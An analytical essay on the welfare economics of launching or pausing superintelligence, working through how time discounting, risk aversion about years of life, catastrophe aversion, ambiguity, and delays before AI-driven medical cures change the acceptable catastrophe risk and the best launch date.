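The risk of extinction is a reason to discount future benefits, since they are worthless if nobody is alive to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) set aside every other motive for discounting and ask how extinction risk differs from ordinary mortality. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out. A selfish person treats the two dangers alike, multiplying the value of next year by (1 − m)(1 − M).

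Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves also multiplies by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. In a stable population, births replace deaths, so individual mortality drops out and only M remains. This is because a family line with children can survive the death of one member but not the death of everyone. Even if we count only copies of a given gene, which a child inherits about half the time, reproduction offsets part of individual mortality but none of the extinction risk.

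Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to make sacrifices now for safety later. This happens because people don't know when extinction would occur. If everyone knew the exact date, extinction would give them no reason to put less weight on the years before it.

The inference is weaker when the policy would reduce the danger itself. A 20% risk spread evenly over 20 years adds about 1.1% a year to the discount rate (own calculation). But halving a 20% risk also saves ten times as many expected lives as halving a 2% risk, which easily outweighs the extra discounting. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe an intervention will lower the risk, since they can support it and become more patient at the same time. One of their examples is a pause in developing dangerous AI, and the exception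 normally applies to anyone deciding whether to pause. The paradox fits better where people think nothing can be done, though Growiec and Prettner derive it from a theoretical model and don't test it on actual changes in belief.

If AI would leave the risk of extinction from other causes unchanged, a planner can add that risk to ρ. When success adds 20 years of life and ρ is zero, a background risk of 10% a century lowers the cutoff only from 33% to 32%. Lowering it to 20% would take a background risk of about 81% a century. If AI removed the 10% risk, the cutoff would rise to 36% (own calculations). Growiec and Prettner think it unclear whether AI would reduce such risks or increase them, for instance by helping to design pathogens.

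### Should later years count for less?

The main argument against any pure time preference is that the date of a harm doesn't change how much it matters, so pain next century is as bad as the same pain today. The economist Frank Ramsey, whose 1920s work underlies much of modern growth theory, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". At a ρ of 3%, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing 20 deaths in a hundred years, or about 400 in two hundred. Even at 0.5%, it is worth as much as preventing about 1.6 deaths in a hundred years (own calculations).

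Defenders of a positive discount rate often appeal to how people behave. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and tended to be less patient about health than about money. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even if success gave people 1,400 years, the cutoff would be about 7% at the experimental rate, compared with 32% at a 5% rate (own calculation), so the planner would accept the running case only at the lower rate.

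The experimental figure is a poor guide to this decision. Estimates vary enormously with context, and in one study people were more patient when surrounded by natural landscapes than by urban ones. Growiec and Prettner suggest that impatience evolved because animals that wait too long in an unpredictable environment may die before they benefit. That may well explain why people discount, but it doesn't justify discounting on behalf of others. A measured rate may also include the chance of dying, which the models already count separately.

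A better argument for discounting is that giving every generation equal weight could demand too much of the present one. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, argued that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. In Bostrom's *Astronomical waste*, for example, one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of ten million years. At a ρ of 0.5%, everything that happens more than a thousand years from now has less than 1% of the total weight (own calculation), so no such delay could be worthwhile. But a constant ρ doesn't quite capture partiality towards one's own generation, because someone may care more about their grandchildren than about strangers in the year 3000 while caring equally about strangers in the years 3000 and 4000.

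Another argument for discounting is technical. Without it, two endless futures can both have infinite value, and the planner cannot compare them. Growiec and Prettner leave several results undefined for this reason, and Jones stopped at −0.45% to keep his totals finite. But a small yearly chance of extinction would often solve the problem just as well, without treating later people as less important.

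The objection about fairness between generations is weaker when people discount their own later years, as they do in Bostrom's model. A 30-year-old who gives little weight to their life at 900 wrongs nobody else, though they might regret it if they lived that long. They may feel only a weak connection to a future self who shares few of their memories or plans. A planner could therefore reasonably discount the distant years of a single long life without discounting the lives of people born later.

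Experts remain divided about the right rate for society. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 of them. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5%, and the mean was 1.1% because a minority gave much higher answers. Raising the rate from zero to 1.1% lowers the cutoff for a success that adds 20 years of life from 33% to 23%, so the planner still accepts a 20% risk. The effect on timing is larger. With the rising death rate and a life twice as good after launch, the planner waits about eight years at zero, under seven at 0.5% and a little over five at 1.1% (own calculations).

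## Risk aversion about income, about years of life, and about everyone dying at once

A 30-year-old might care little about being alive at 900 because that year is so far away, or because they would already have had 870 more years by then. In the second case, extra years lose value as they accumulate, even without any time preference. Economists call this risk aversion, the same term they use when extra income loses value. Some people would also rather a given number of people died separately than all at once.

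### How quickly do extra years lose value?

Bostrom illustrates risk aversion about years of life with a coin toss. Heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you immediately. He thinks few people would accept, and that some would refuse even if heads also brought $10,000 or one more year. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the original toss and would accept it with either bonus.

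To model this, he gives x years of life a utility of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is Jones's curve for income without the added constant. Economists call it constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). If people have L0 years left without AI and L1 years after a successful launch, the risk cutoff becomes

1 − (L0/L1)^(1−γ).

Bostrom's central value for γ is 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35 that he draws from health economics. At 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times.

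| γ for years of life | Cutoff if success gives 1,400 years | Cutoff if success gives 60 years | Verdict at 20% if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | Proceed |
| 0.15 | 95% | 29% | Proceed |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% | Proceed |
| 0.35 | 90% | 23% | Proceed |
| 0.45 | 86% | 20% | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% | Do not proceed |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | Do not proceed |

*Own calculations, with 40 years of remaining life without AI.*

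No level of risk aversion within Bostrom's range reverses the choice in the running case. If success adds only 20 years of life, the planner refuses a 20% risk once γ, the risk-aversion parameter, exceeds about 0.45. If success gives 1,400 years, the planner refuses the same risk only once γ exceeds 0.94.

The coin toss is weak evidence for any particular γ. Refusing the plain toss shows only that γ is above zero, and refusing it with a bonus year shows only that γ is above about 0.02. With a γ of 0.26, a person with 40 years left would accept the toss only if heads brought at least 102 years. If they would refuse even when heads brought 1,400 years, their γ is above 0.8 (own calculations). Such people may well exist, and they would also refuse a 20% risk of death for an extra 20 years.

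Mild risk aversion matters more when combined with mild discounting. If success gives 60 years, a planner with a γ of 0.26 and no time preference accepts a 20% risk, as does a planner with a ρ of 1.5% and no risk aversion. A planner with both refuses that risk and accepts at most 16% (own calculation).

### When γ reaches 1

The cutoff falls to zero at γ = 1 because the utility of a life of length x is then log x, which falls towards minus infinity as x approaches zero. The same happens at higher values of γ. Any chance of immediate death, multiplied by minus infinity, outweighs any finite benefit. A planner with this utility function would turn down a million healthy years if they came with a one-in-a-billion risk of dying today. Anyone who crosses a road to get lunch accepts a small risk of death for a much smaller benefit, and so does not have these preferences.

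Estimates of γ for income are mostly 1 or higher, so applying them to years of life would rule out every launch. Jones's planner can still launch at a γ of 2 only because Jones adds a constant for the value of being alive.

The ban also depends on counting years from today. Consider a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70. Counted from birth, a failed launch leaves them with a life of 30 years instead of zero. With γ = 1, they would accept a risk of up to 78% for 1,400 years of further life, and up to 23% to reach 90. With γ = 2, these cutoffs are 42% and 14% (own calculations). There is some case for counting from birth, since people judge lives as wholes and regard an early death as especially bad. But a newborn would still face the ban, and the method would probably understate how much older people feel they have at stake.

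### A ceiling on the value of a long life

As a check, Bostrom tries a second function, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which gives x years a utility of

(1 − e^(−κx))/κ.

He sets κ at about 0.004 so that the two functions have the same relative risk aversion at 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, which is the value of a successful launch if life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%.

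Under CARA, the value of a life has a ceiling of 1/κ, or 250 years at full value. A life of 1,400 years is worth nearly that much, which is only about seven times the value of a 40-year life. The cutoff for a 1,400-year life is therefore 85%, down from 93% under CRRA, while the cutoff for an extra 20 years is 31%, up from 26% (own calculations). Relative risk aversion under CARA is κx, which rises with the length of life, so CARA is stricter than CRRA about very long lives and more lenient about ordinary ones.

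Bostrom finds that utility functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) give broadly similar launch dates in most of his scenarios. CARA can give much more cautious dates when the discount rate is low and life after AI is far better. He uses CRRA, a power function, as his main model because power functions usually fit the health data better.

That fit is little help at 1,400 years, because nobody has lived that long or chosen between such lives from experience. Two curves that agree closely up to 90 can differ by a factor of two at 1,400. But the choice between launching now and never launching depends very little on the distant part of the curve. At γ = 0.26, a success that gave people 54 years instead of 40 would justify a 20% risk (own calculation). The planner would still proceed at that risk even if the other 1,346 years were worthless.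 Extrapolation is therefore a serious problem only if people might not value even the first 14 extra years.

### Are deaths worse when they come together?

A launch that was certain to kill 1.64 billion people, chosen at random, would give each person the same 20% chance of dying as in the running case. Jones's planner treats the two as equally bad. In his example, losing 10% of the population for certain is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people instinctively see these risks as different, and that following this instinct could lead to lower cutoffs.

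*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number is the same. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose the certain loss of 1.64 billion people over a 20% chance of losing everyone. A catastrophe-accepting planner would choose the gamble, and a neutral one would be indifferent.

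The main argument for neutrality is that each person's chance of dying is the same under a certain loss of 20% of the population as under a 20% chance of extinction. A planner who strictly preferred the certain loss would also accept a slightly larger one, say 21% of the population, to avoid the chance of extinction. That would raise everyone's risk of death just to rule out everyone dying at once, which is hard to justify to anyone affected unless they also care about something beyond their own survival.

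Sometimes a shared fate even seems better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will mourn the others. Extinction likewise leaves nobody to grieve, whereas a launch that killed 1.64 billion people would leave about 6.6 billion survivors, most of whom would have lost someone close.

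On the other side, the American president and vice-president avoid flying together because the country needs someone to govern it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with a certainty that 200 people die. The expected loss is the same, but he argues that 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the American population, would be far more than a million times as bad as 200 deaths. This seems right, because so many deaths would also ruin the lives of the survivors.

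Sunstein's argument doesn't fully apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors to live with the aftermath. Extinction is worse than the deaths themselves mainly because it also prevents later generations from existing and destroys things that living people hoped would outlast them. A planner who has already counted those losses would partly double-count them by adding aversion to common fate.

### What people choose when lives are at stake

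Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results, of which three show catastrophe aversion, 13 show the opposite and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people in London whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were.

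The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Another team found that 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to save 99 others rather than expose all 100 to a 1% risk each, but in a later replication 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

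Most of these problems involve fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, and all the choices were hypothetical. People may also fail to feel how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand, which would make them seem more accepting of catastrophe than they would be on reflection. The surveys are therefore poor evidence that people would regard extinction as no worse than scattered deaths. But they are evidence against the assumption that the public generally wants large accidents to be given extra weight.

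Many respondents seem to dislike singling people out to die. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed that this concern conflicts with catastrophe aversion when individual risks are independent, because sharing a danger more equally makes multiple deaths more likely. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) extends the conflict to cases where nobody knows how correlated people's risks are. If everyone faces a 20% risk of death, almost certainly about 1.64 billion people would die if the risks were independent, but either nobody or all 8.2 billion would die if they were perfectly correlated. It would be monstrous to remove this uncertainty by choosing a fifth of humanity to die.

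### How common-fate aversion changes the cutoff

Rheinberger and Treich describe welfare functions that, unlike the usual ones in economics, are not neutral about catastrophes. One averages welfare across people within each possible outcome, applies a curve to that average, and then averages the results across outcomes. Suppose two people each have welfare 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and the curve is a square root. If a coin flip determines whether both live or both die, the gamble scores 0.5. If it determines which one dies, average welfare is 0.5 either way and the score is √0.5, or about 0.71. A planner using this function therefore prefers one certain death to an even chance of two deaths or none.

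Applied to AI, a curve of this kind lowers the cutoff, as risk aversion about years of life does, and the two effects can add up. With a γ of 0.26 for years of life, the cutoff for a success that adds 20 years was 26%. Applying the same mild curve again to humanity's average welfare lowers it to just under 20%, so the planner narrowly refuses the running case. If success gives 1,400 years, the cutoff is still 86% (own calculations).

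Bostrom's timing model already contains some aversion to everyone dying at once, although he presents it as risk aversion about years of life. He averages the years that people would live, including those who die during the wait, and applies the risk-aversion curve to that average. A cancer death during a pause therefore lowers the average slightly, whereas a catastrophe puts all the remaining years at risk together.

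Without discounting, and with his original death rate, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the wait before launch in the running case from eight months to a little over three years. If the curve applies to each person's own lifespan instead, so that an early death from cancer is as bad for the victim as an early death from AI, the wait is only about 11 months (own calculations). Most of the added caution in this case therefore comes from treating everyone dying at once as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

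Aversion to everyone dying at once favours pausing as long as AI is the main thing that could cause it. A planner with this aversion should also give extra weight to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If a successful AI launch would greatly reduce those dangers, the same aversion would also give some reason to launch.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Under expected utility, a planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Risk-weighted expected utility, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows extra caution even if every year of life is equally valuable. The planner starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of achieving it. A cautious planner might square that probability, so an 80% chance of success gets a weight of 64%.

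Such a planner must apply the same caution to life without AI. With a constant death rate, squaring the chance of surviving to each date halves the value of an average lifespan, so if success gives an average of 60 years, those years are worth 30. A planner who mistakenly treated the 40 years without AI as guaranteed would value them at the full 40 and refuse to launch even with no risk of catastrophe.

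Those 40 years are also uncertain, so they are worth 20 on the same scale. Launching at a 20% risk is worth 0.64 × 30, or 19.2, so the planner still narrowly refuses. The highest risk the planner would accept is 18%, compared with 33% under expected utility. If success gives 1,400 years, it is 83% (own calculations). Squaring is only an example, and with a milder weighting the planner would also accept the 20% risk for the 20-year gain.

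The rule makes no difference if the planner cares only about whether humanity reaches a long future. In the earlier example, launching raised the chance of a long future from 30% to 80%. Both options are gambles between the same two outcomes, so the higher chance is better however cautious the planner is. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) similarly argues that its case for prioritising the far future still holds under risk aversion. Risk weighting therefore tends to favour pausing when the planner has a fairly good status quo to lose, but much less when the status quo is itself a poor gamble.

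### When nobody knows the probability

All of these calculations take the catastrophe probability as known. Suppose instead that one expert puts it at 5% and another at 35%, and the planner trusts them equally. A planner who maximizes expected utility averages the two and acts as if the risk were 20%. An ambiguity-averse planner dislikes not knowing the probability and is more cautious than a known 20% risk would imply.

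The strictest version, maxmin expected utility, ranks each option by its expected value under the least favourable plausible belief. If success gives 60 years, a launch is worth 39 years (0.65 × 60) on the pessimistic estimate, compared with 40 years without AI. The planner therefore refuses, although the average risk of 20% is well below the 33% cutoff. If success gives 1,400 years, the pessimistic value is 910 years and the planner proceeds. Milder versions use both estimates but give more weight to the worse one.

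*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) uses experts' disagreement about AI to introduce a more general problem. Its planner wants to respect people's beliefs and tastes but fears that their beliefs are wrong in unknown ways. Under the paper's first set of assumptions, the planner always adopts one person's beliefs instead of averaging several people's, because the planner regards an average as a statistical artefact with less knowledge behind it than any of the beliefs it combines. The planner can average beliefs under stricter conditions, including that people have different tastes and that some of them share at least one plausible belief.

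In the example, such a planner would act on 5% or 35%, never 20%. If success adds 20 years, a belief of 5% supports launching and a belief of 35% supports refusing. Fear of being wrong therefore doesn't always make a planner cautious, because one who settles on the optimist's model will launch.

The future without AI is also uncertain. If the planner thinks the chance that everyone will soon die of something else could be as high as 5%, and that a successful launch would prevent this, the worst case without AI falls from 40 years to 38. That is below the 39 years from launching, so even the maxmin planner launches (own calculation). But people know far more about ordinary death rates than about superintelligence, so in most cases ambiguity aversion probably favours not launching.

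It gives less support to a temporary pause. A planner who doesn't know how fast safety research will progress must consider that it may not progress at all. In that worst case, people die during the wait and the risk at the end is the same. A strict maxmin planner would therefore launch at once if the pessimistic risk were acceptable and never launch if it were not, unless the planner could learn something about the danger by waiting.

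Whether a planner should be ambiguity averse on other people's behalf is a separate question. Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments people often prefer unknown probabilities to known ones when they face losses or unlikely events. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that if a citizen willingly accepts an uncertain option that offers her a better life, a planner has no good reason to impose more caution on her. The argument is persuasive for a treatment she can take alone, but an AI launch would also impose the risk on people who would refuse it.

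## Would AI-accelerated medicine save people who are dying now?

The case for launching superintelligence for the sake of living people assumes that a successful launch would prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, and that the treatments would arrive while those people were still alive. It needs some reason to think this might happen, just as a patient who volunteers for an untested treatment usually has some reason to think it might work.

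### From faster discovery to rejuvenation

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, and that human lifespan might double to about 150. He expected AI to do the work of a huge team of skilled biologists, choosing questions, designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure what happens inside cells. Bostrom, who cites the essay, goes further and expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and return old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's.

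A lifespan of 150 would be more than enough for the argument. The average person is a little over 30 and would have about 115 years left instead of 40, so the cutoff without discounting would be 65% (own calculation).

Medicine would have to slow ageing to achieve this, because lower death rates alone add surprisingly little to life expectancy. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, so treatments that halved the death rate at every age would give each person the risks of someone eight years younger. That would add a little under eight years to an average remaining life of 40. The cutoff would then be 16%, so the planner would refuse the running case (own calculations).

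In Jones's model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy, but only because the death rate doesn't rise with age. Even Bostrom's more modest case, in which people gain 20 years while ageing remains untreated, would require death rates at every age to fall by about five-sixths (own calculation).

Demographers doubt that ordinary medical progress will get that far. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 unless medicine slows ageing itself. Their finding supports Bostrom's assumption that most people have only decades left without AI, but it is little help in judging his predictions about life after a launch, because the historical data include no treatment for ageing.

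### Why cures take time

AI has already helped design drugs that doctors have given to patients. In 2025, Insilico Medicine and its collaborators published a trial of rentosertib, for which AI had helped choose both the biological target and the molecule. The trial randomly assigned 71 people in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety and was too small and short to show whether the drug extends life.

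AI can speed up the search for a drug more easily than the trials that follow. Going from a first human trial to approval has typically taken about ten years, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail. Better design could reduce the failures. Amodei also argued that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so a very effective one would pass more quickly. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which supports his argument.

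A treatment for ageing would be harder to develop quickly than a vaccine. Few healthy 50-year-olds die in any given year, so a trial would need many years or very many participants to detect a difference in their death rates. Researchers could start with very old patients or track biological markers of ageing, but before relying on the markers they would have to establish that a change in them predicts a longer life.

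Most of the world also has to wait for a treatment after it is approved. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, yet most Africans who needed it waited a decade or more.

For similar reasons, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly. But in his main model, the death rate drops to its final level on the day superintelligence launches. Some lag seems likely, because although a superintelligence could presumably design better treatments and run better trials than earlier systems, it would still have to make the treatments, deliver them to billions of people and wait for their bodies to respond.

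### What a lag does to the cutoff

Suppose the launch succeeds, but people go on dying at the old rate m0 for L years before the death rate falls to m1. A successful launch is then worth

(1 − w)/(ρ + m0) + w/(ρ + m1), where w = e^(−(ρ + m0)L).

The first term is the value of the years during the lag, and the second is the value of everything afterwards. The weight w shrinks as the lag grows, because some people die before the cures arrive and the planner discounts later years. Never launching is still worth 1/(ρ + m0), as in the common formula for longer lives.

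| Lag before cures | Cutoff without discounting | Cutoff at a ρ of 1.5% | Cutoff at a ρ of 3% | Verdict at 20%, with a ρ of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 61% | 44% | Proceed |
| 10 years | 96% | 51% | 31% | Proceed |
| 20 years | 95% | 41% | 21% | Proceed |
| 30 years | 94% | 32% | 13% | Do not proceed |

*Own calculations with Bostrom's death rates and 1,400 years of life after the cures arrive.*

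Without discounting, a ten-year lag barely changes the cutoff because the gain from a success is so large. A success with no lag adds 1,360 years to the 40 that people have now, or 34 times as many. If 22% of people die during the lag, the average gain falls to about 26 times the current 40 years. The cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and those 40 years, so the lag lowers it only from 34/35 (about 97%) to 26/27 (about 96%).

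At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, the gain starts at only 0.79 times the status quo. The same 22% of people die during the lag, and discounting cuts the survivors' gain by another 26%, which leaves 0.46 times the status quo. The break-even risk is then 31% (0.46/1.46). A planner using this rate should refuse the running case if the cures take more than about 21 years (own calculations).

These figures again use a death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for the next few years. With the earlier rate, which starts at 0.76% and rises as people age, the cutoff at 3% is 35% with no lag, 30% with a ten-year lag and 25% with a twenty-year lag. It falls below 20% when the lag reaches about 28 years. Each year of lag lowers the cutoff by less because more people survive the wait. But about 720 million of the people now alive would still die during a ten-year lag, and about 1.65 billion during a twenty-year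 lag, which is roughly the expected death toll of a launch at 20% risk (own calculations).

Old and ill people have the strongest reason to want an early launch, but they also lose the most if cures lag behind it. Someone with a 10% yearly risk of dying and a ρ of 3% would accept up to a 76% chance of catastrophe if cures came at once. That falls to 47% with a ten-year lag and 19% with a twenty-year lag, the latter slightly less than the average person would accept (own calculations). A patient with months to live would almost certainly die before a new treatment reached them, even if the launch happened today.

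Other benefits of AI could arrive before the medical ones. If AI made life twice as good from the day of the launch, the cutoff at 3% would be 60% even if cures took twenty years (own calculation). The argument for launching would then be mainly about making lives richer and more pleasant, rather than saving people who are about to die.

The lag also delays the best launch date, especially for a planner who discounts. When the risk falls by 10% a year and life after AI is no better than before, the best wait at a ρ of 3% grows from 2.6 years to almost six with a ten-year lag, and to almost ten with a twenty-year lag. Without discounting, it grows only from about eight months to nine with a ten-year lag, and to ten with a twenty-year lag (own calculations with the original death rate). Governments might be able to get through some of the lag during the pause by building trial networks and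 factories for superintelligence to use later.

### Medicine without superintelligence

Narrower AI systems or ordinary biotechnology could also help people live longer during a pause. Bostrom tests this by letting the death rate fall to 0.07% as soon as superintelligence becomes available, before anyone launches it. His planner is mildly risk-averse about years of life and expects life to become twice as good after a launch. The risk of catastrophe falls quickly for the first 16 months and much more slowly after that.

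| Death rate while the launch is on hold | ρ | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from a 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 26.4 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 43.0 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.6 years |

*Results from Bostrom, for a superintelligence that is available now and a risk that falls by 5% a year after the first 16 months, then by 2% a year after about six years.*

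In the running case with a ρ of 3%, ending almost all deaths from ageing leaves the wait unchanged. For each year of waiting, the planner loses 2.5% of the value of a launch to deaths and 3% to impatience. The breakthrough removes nearly all of the first loss but none of the second, and people are still waiting for a life twice as good. After 16 months, the risk falls by only 5% a year, which is too little to justify even the smaller loss. If it fell by 10% a year at that stage, the breakthrough would lengthen the wait from 1.3 years to 3.3.

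The commenter DaystarEld is one of the critics who fault Bostrom for never estimating the chance of such a breakthrough. DaystarEld adds that people aged 30 or 40 might live to see radical life extension arrive some other way. On this view, the paper's advice suits someone over 60 with cancer better than the living population as a whole.

Age makes a large difference here. A healthy 40-year-old in a rich country has about a four in five chance of being alive in 30 years, while an 80-year-old has almost none (own calculation, assuming death rates double every eight years). If a cure that didn't depend on launching AI were certain to reach everyone within about 21 years, launching at a 20% risk would be no better for the average person than never launching (own calculation, with the rising death rate and no discounting).

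Nobody can promise such a cure, but Bostrom's simplest timing model can include a chance of one. Let λ be the yearly probability that medicine achieves, without superintelligence, everything a successful launch would have done for lifespan. If it does, people gain their long lives without taking the risk. Waiting another year then brings an extra benefit of λ × p/m1 years, and the threshold for launch becomes

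(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + λ).

The chance of an independent cure therefore has the same effect on the threshold as faster safety progress.

| Yearly chance of an independent cure | Chance within 30 years | Wait if AI risk falls by 10% a year | Wait if AI risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8 years | None |
| 2% | 45% | 9 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 78% | 11 years | 15 years |

*Own calculations for a 20% starting risk, with the rising death rate, no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life.*

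When safety research is going well, the planner already waits for it, and the hope of a cure lengthens the pause by only a few years. When safety research is slow, that hope can justify a 15-year pause where the planner would otherwise launch immediately. DaystarEld's complaint therefore matters most when launching at once is optimal in the original model because waiting improves safety so little. How much it matters depends on λ, the yearly chance of matching everything superintelligence could do for lifespan. A λ of 5% looks optimistic given how little medicine has done about ageing so far.

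In his replies to comments, Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But he says technical progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change global death rates. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research. He sees this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available systems are most useful. If people somehow became safe both individually and collectively, he says, the interests of living people would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

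He is more doubtful about cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He thinks that for decades there has been a fair chance that the available methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Another commenter points out that the surgery argument supports cryonics better than it supports superintelligence. Someone who will otherwise die has little to lose from a method that may fail, and a failure harms nobody else. Cryonics has that advantage over launching superintelligence, but a person preserved during a pause would still depend on someone eventually developing the technology to revive them.

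### Could a pause exempt medical AI?

A pause might stop dangerous AI research and let medical work continue, if narrower systems could deliver much of the medical benefit. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay *the costs of caution* argues that curing cancer does not require AI that can do everything a human can, so there are options between full speed and a full stop. The reader adds that societies already accept slower medicine in return for safety, for instance by requiring ethical trials even though some patients die before a treatment becomes available.

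A pause could most easily exempt specialised medical tools, such as a model that predicts the shape of a protein or screens molecules for toxicity. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones, could allow many of them. But Amodei's prediction of a century's progress in a decade depends on AI that can plan and carry out research across all of biology. Such a system could probably do AI research as well, so a pause that exempted it would allow much of what it was meant to stop.

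Specialised systems can also be dangerous, since some of the knowledge a model uses to design medicines could also help it design a pathogen. In Bostrom's results, doubling the death rate cuts the wait in the running example from about 16 months to under seven. If a careless exemption for these systems raised the death rate, it could therefore weaken the case for the pause. Regulators would also have to stop companies from labelling general research as medical.

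A well-enforced exemption could still greatly benefit people now alive. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the planner with no time preference would wait about 13 years instead of eight if the exemption halved death rates at every age soon after the pause began, and the risk at launch would be about 5% instead of 8% (own calculation, with the rising death rate). Most drugs that entered their first trials when the pause began would arrive too late to lower death rates that soon, so in a pause of a few years the benefit would come mainly from treatments already in late trials and from wider use of treatments that already work.

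## How much safety a delay buys

The 13-year wait in that example depends on the risk falling by 10% every year. If the catastrophe probability instead stays at 20% and the death rate is constant, the planner faces the same choice next year as today, except that some people will have died. A planner who counts only living people should therefore launch now or never, and ρ, γ and the quality of life after AI affect only which of the two is better. The planner should launch now if success gives people 1,400 years, but never if it adds only 20 years and ρ is 3%.

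Waiting makes sense only if safety improves fast enough. Rearranging Bostrom's undiscounted timing rule gives the minimum rate of safety progress at which a little more delay is worthwhile:

r > (m0 − m1)/p − m0.

| Current catastrophe probability | Yearly fall needed, at a death rate of 2.5% | Yearly fall needed, at a death rate of 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
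| 10% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |

*Own calculations, with 1,400 years of life after a success.*

Safety research must progress faster to justify a delay when the risk is smaller, because cutting a small risk by a tenth saves fewer lives than cutting a large one by a tenth. Whatever their values, the planner needs evidence to judge whether research will progress that fast.

### Safety progress against other dangers

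In Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, waiting makes the launch safer but risks extinction from other causes first. The chance of reaching a good future is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Let s be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, p the chance that the launch fails, and r the proportion by which p falls each year. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion s and raises the chance of a successful launch by a proportion r × p/(1 − p). The planner should launch when these are equal, which happens when p falls to s/(s + r). The 29-year wait found earlier comes from this threshold.

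Only survival matters in this model, so risk aversion (γ) makes no difference, but the discount rate (ρ) does. If life before launch matters little compared with life after it, discounting has the same effect as extra background risk, and the threshold becomes (s + ρ)/(s + ρ + r). A ρ of 0.5% cuts the wait from 29 years to 12, and at 3% the planner launches immediately (own calculations).

A government concerned mainly with its own survival would also launch sooner than humanity should. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it, it waits about eight years, until the AI risk falls to 8.7%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead it to launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%. Sharing safety research could therefore backfire. But on the same assumptions, starting from 12%, the government would have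 launched about three years later without the technique (own calculations), so the technique does harm only if something would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

### A pause before faster growth

Houlden adds an initial pause to Jones's first model, in which the planner runs AI for a limited time. While AI runs, it raises growth from 2% to 30% a year. Without a pause, it also carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Each year of pausing cuts that risk by about a tenth. Houlden originally found a pause worthwhile only when γ was close to 1. In that case, the best pause was five years, or 13 years at a lower discount rate.

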